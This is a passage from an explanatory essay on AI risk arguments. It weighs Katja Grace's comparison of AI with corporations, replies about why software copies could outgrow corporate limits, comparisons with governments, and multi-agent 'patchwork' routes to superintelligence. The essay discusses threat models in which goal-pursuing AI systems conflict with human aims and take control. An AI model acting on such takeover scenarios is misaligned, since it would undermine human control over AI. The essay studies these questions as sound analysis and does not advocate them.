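In her essay, Grace also tests a common argument that advanced AI would be dangerous because AIs will pursue goals, those goals will probably conflict with ours, and superhuman ability will let AIs take control. She replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations also pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity wants, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. Yet few people expect a corporation to destroy humanity. She infers that the original argument proves too much, unless its supporters can name a relevant difference between AIs and corporations.

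She suggests some differences herself. Corporations consist of people who can restrain them, and they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. She claims only that the argument has to mention such differences, because being superhuman at some tasks is clearly not enough.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It has relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and spend a lot of effort on coordination. Walmart, the largest private employer, employs about two million people, or roughly one in 4,000 worldwide. Software that anyone can copy has no such limit on its numbers. Arbital adds that corporations face rivals, governments and trading partners whose people think as fast as their own staff. Corporate directors, even those of a tobacco company,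 would also object to a plan that killed them.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that governments are a better guide than corporations to what the most powerful AIs might do, because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. This comparison is less reassuring, because governments have built enough nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe.

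Yudkowsky argues in Arbital that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient in his sense. An unnamed critic replied below the entry that this does not settle the matter, because efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects but almost none of them require it. The critic took Yudkowsky's real complaint to be that AI will become much more powerful than corporations and will never have the same mix of abilities as they do. Even so, the critic thought that people reason better about AI when they imagine an idealised corporation than when they imagine an idealised human.

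As the critic says, a company's inefficiency does not make the comparison useless. But the objection and the answers to it suggest that the size of a system's advantage matters more than whether we call it superhuman. A company can exceed every individual at some tasks and remain under partial human control, but we can't infer from this what would happen with a system that also exceeded all companies and governments.

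### A superintelligence made of many agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next leap in intelligence will come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and that the picture of superintelligence as one godlike machine is almost certainly wrong. They argue that every earlier leap was also social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on knowledge they had not discovered themselves, and writing made bureaucracies possible. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the whole economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was.

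The history is weaker evidence than it seems. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. More importantly, people had to cooperate because they could not enlarge their brains. Developers can enlarge a neural network, so a pattern that held for humans may not hold for software.

Evans and colleagues also have good experimental evidence that disagreement helps reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer, produce what looks like a debate between several viewpoints. This behavior developed without anyone training them for it, and encouraging it made them more accurate on hard problems. But one network produced all of the viewpoints, which suggests that a single system can get some of the benefits of a group. Yudkowsky thinks the distinction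 between a group and a single system hardly matters, because a hundred agents that act coherently have the same practical effects as one.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) makes the more modest claim that the first AGI may be a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. One agent might search for evidence, another write programs and a third check the results, within an automated firm or a market where they trade services. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. The others are building larger systems, finding a new approach to AI, and having AI improve AI. The routes can combine, and a single ASI might consist of millions of copies.

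People may also remain part of the system. Grace argues that we should compare an AI with a person who has the best available tools. A program that makes pictures far faster than an artist of 2015 may be only slightly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an AI art program. A reader replied that if AIs are better than humans, two AIs will beat a human with an AI. This follows only if the second AI is better than the human at what the human contributes. A person who knows what the customer wants, for example, may contribute something that another copy of the same program can't.

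A patchwork of agents has to send each part of a job to the right member. If a project needs ten specialists in turn and the system picks the right one 90% of the time, it will make all ten choices correctly in only about 35% of projects. Adding up the agents' separate skills would therefore overestimate what they can do together. Testing each agent by itself could also underestimate it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which credits the patchwork idea to Tomašev and colleagues, points out that a general ability could arise from how agents interact even though no single agent has it.
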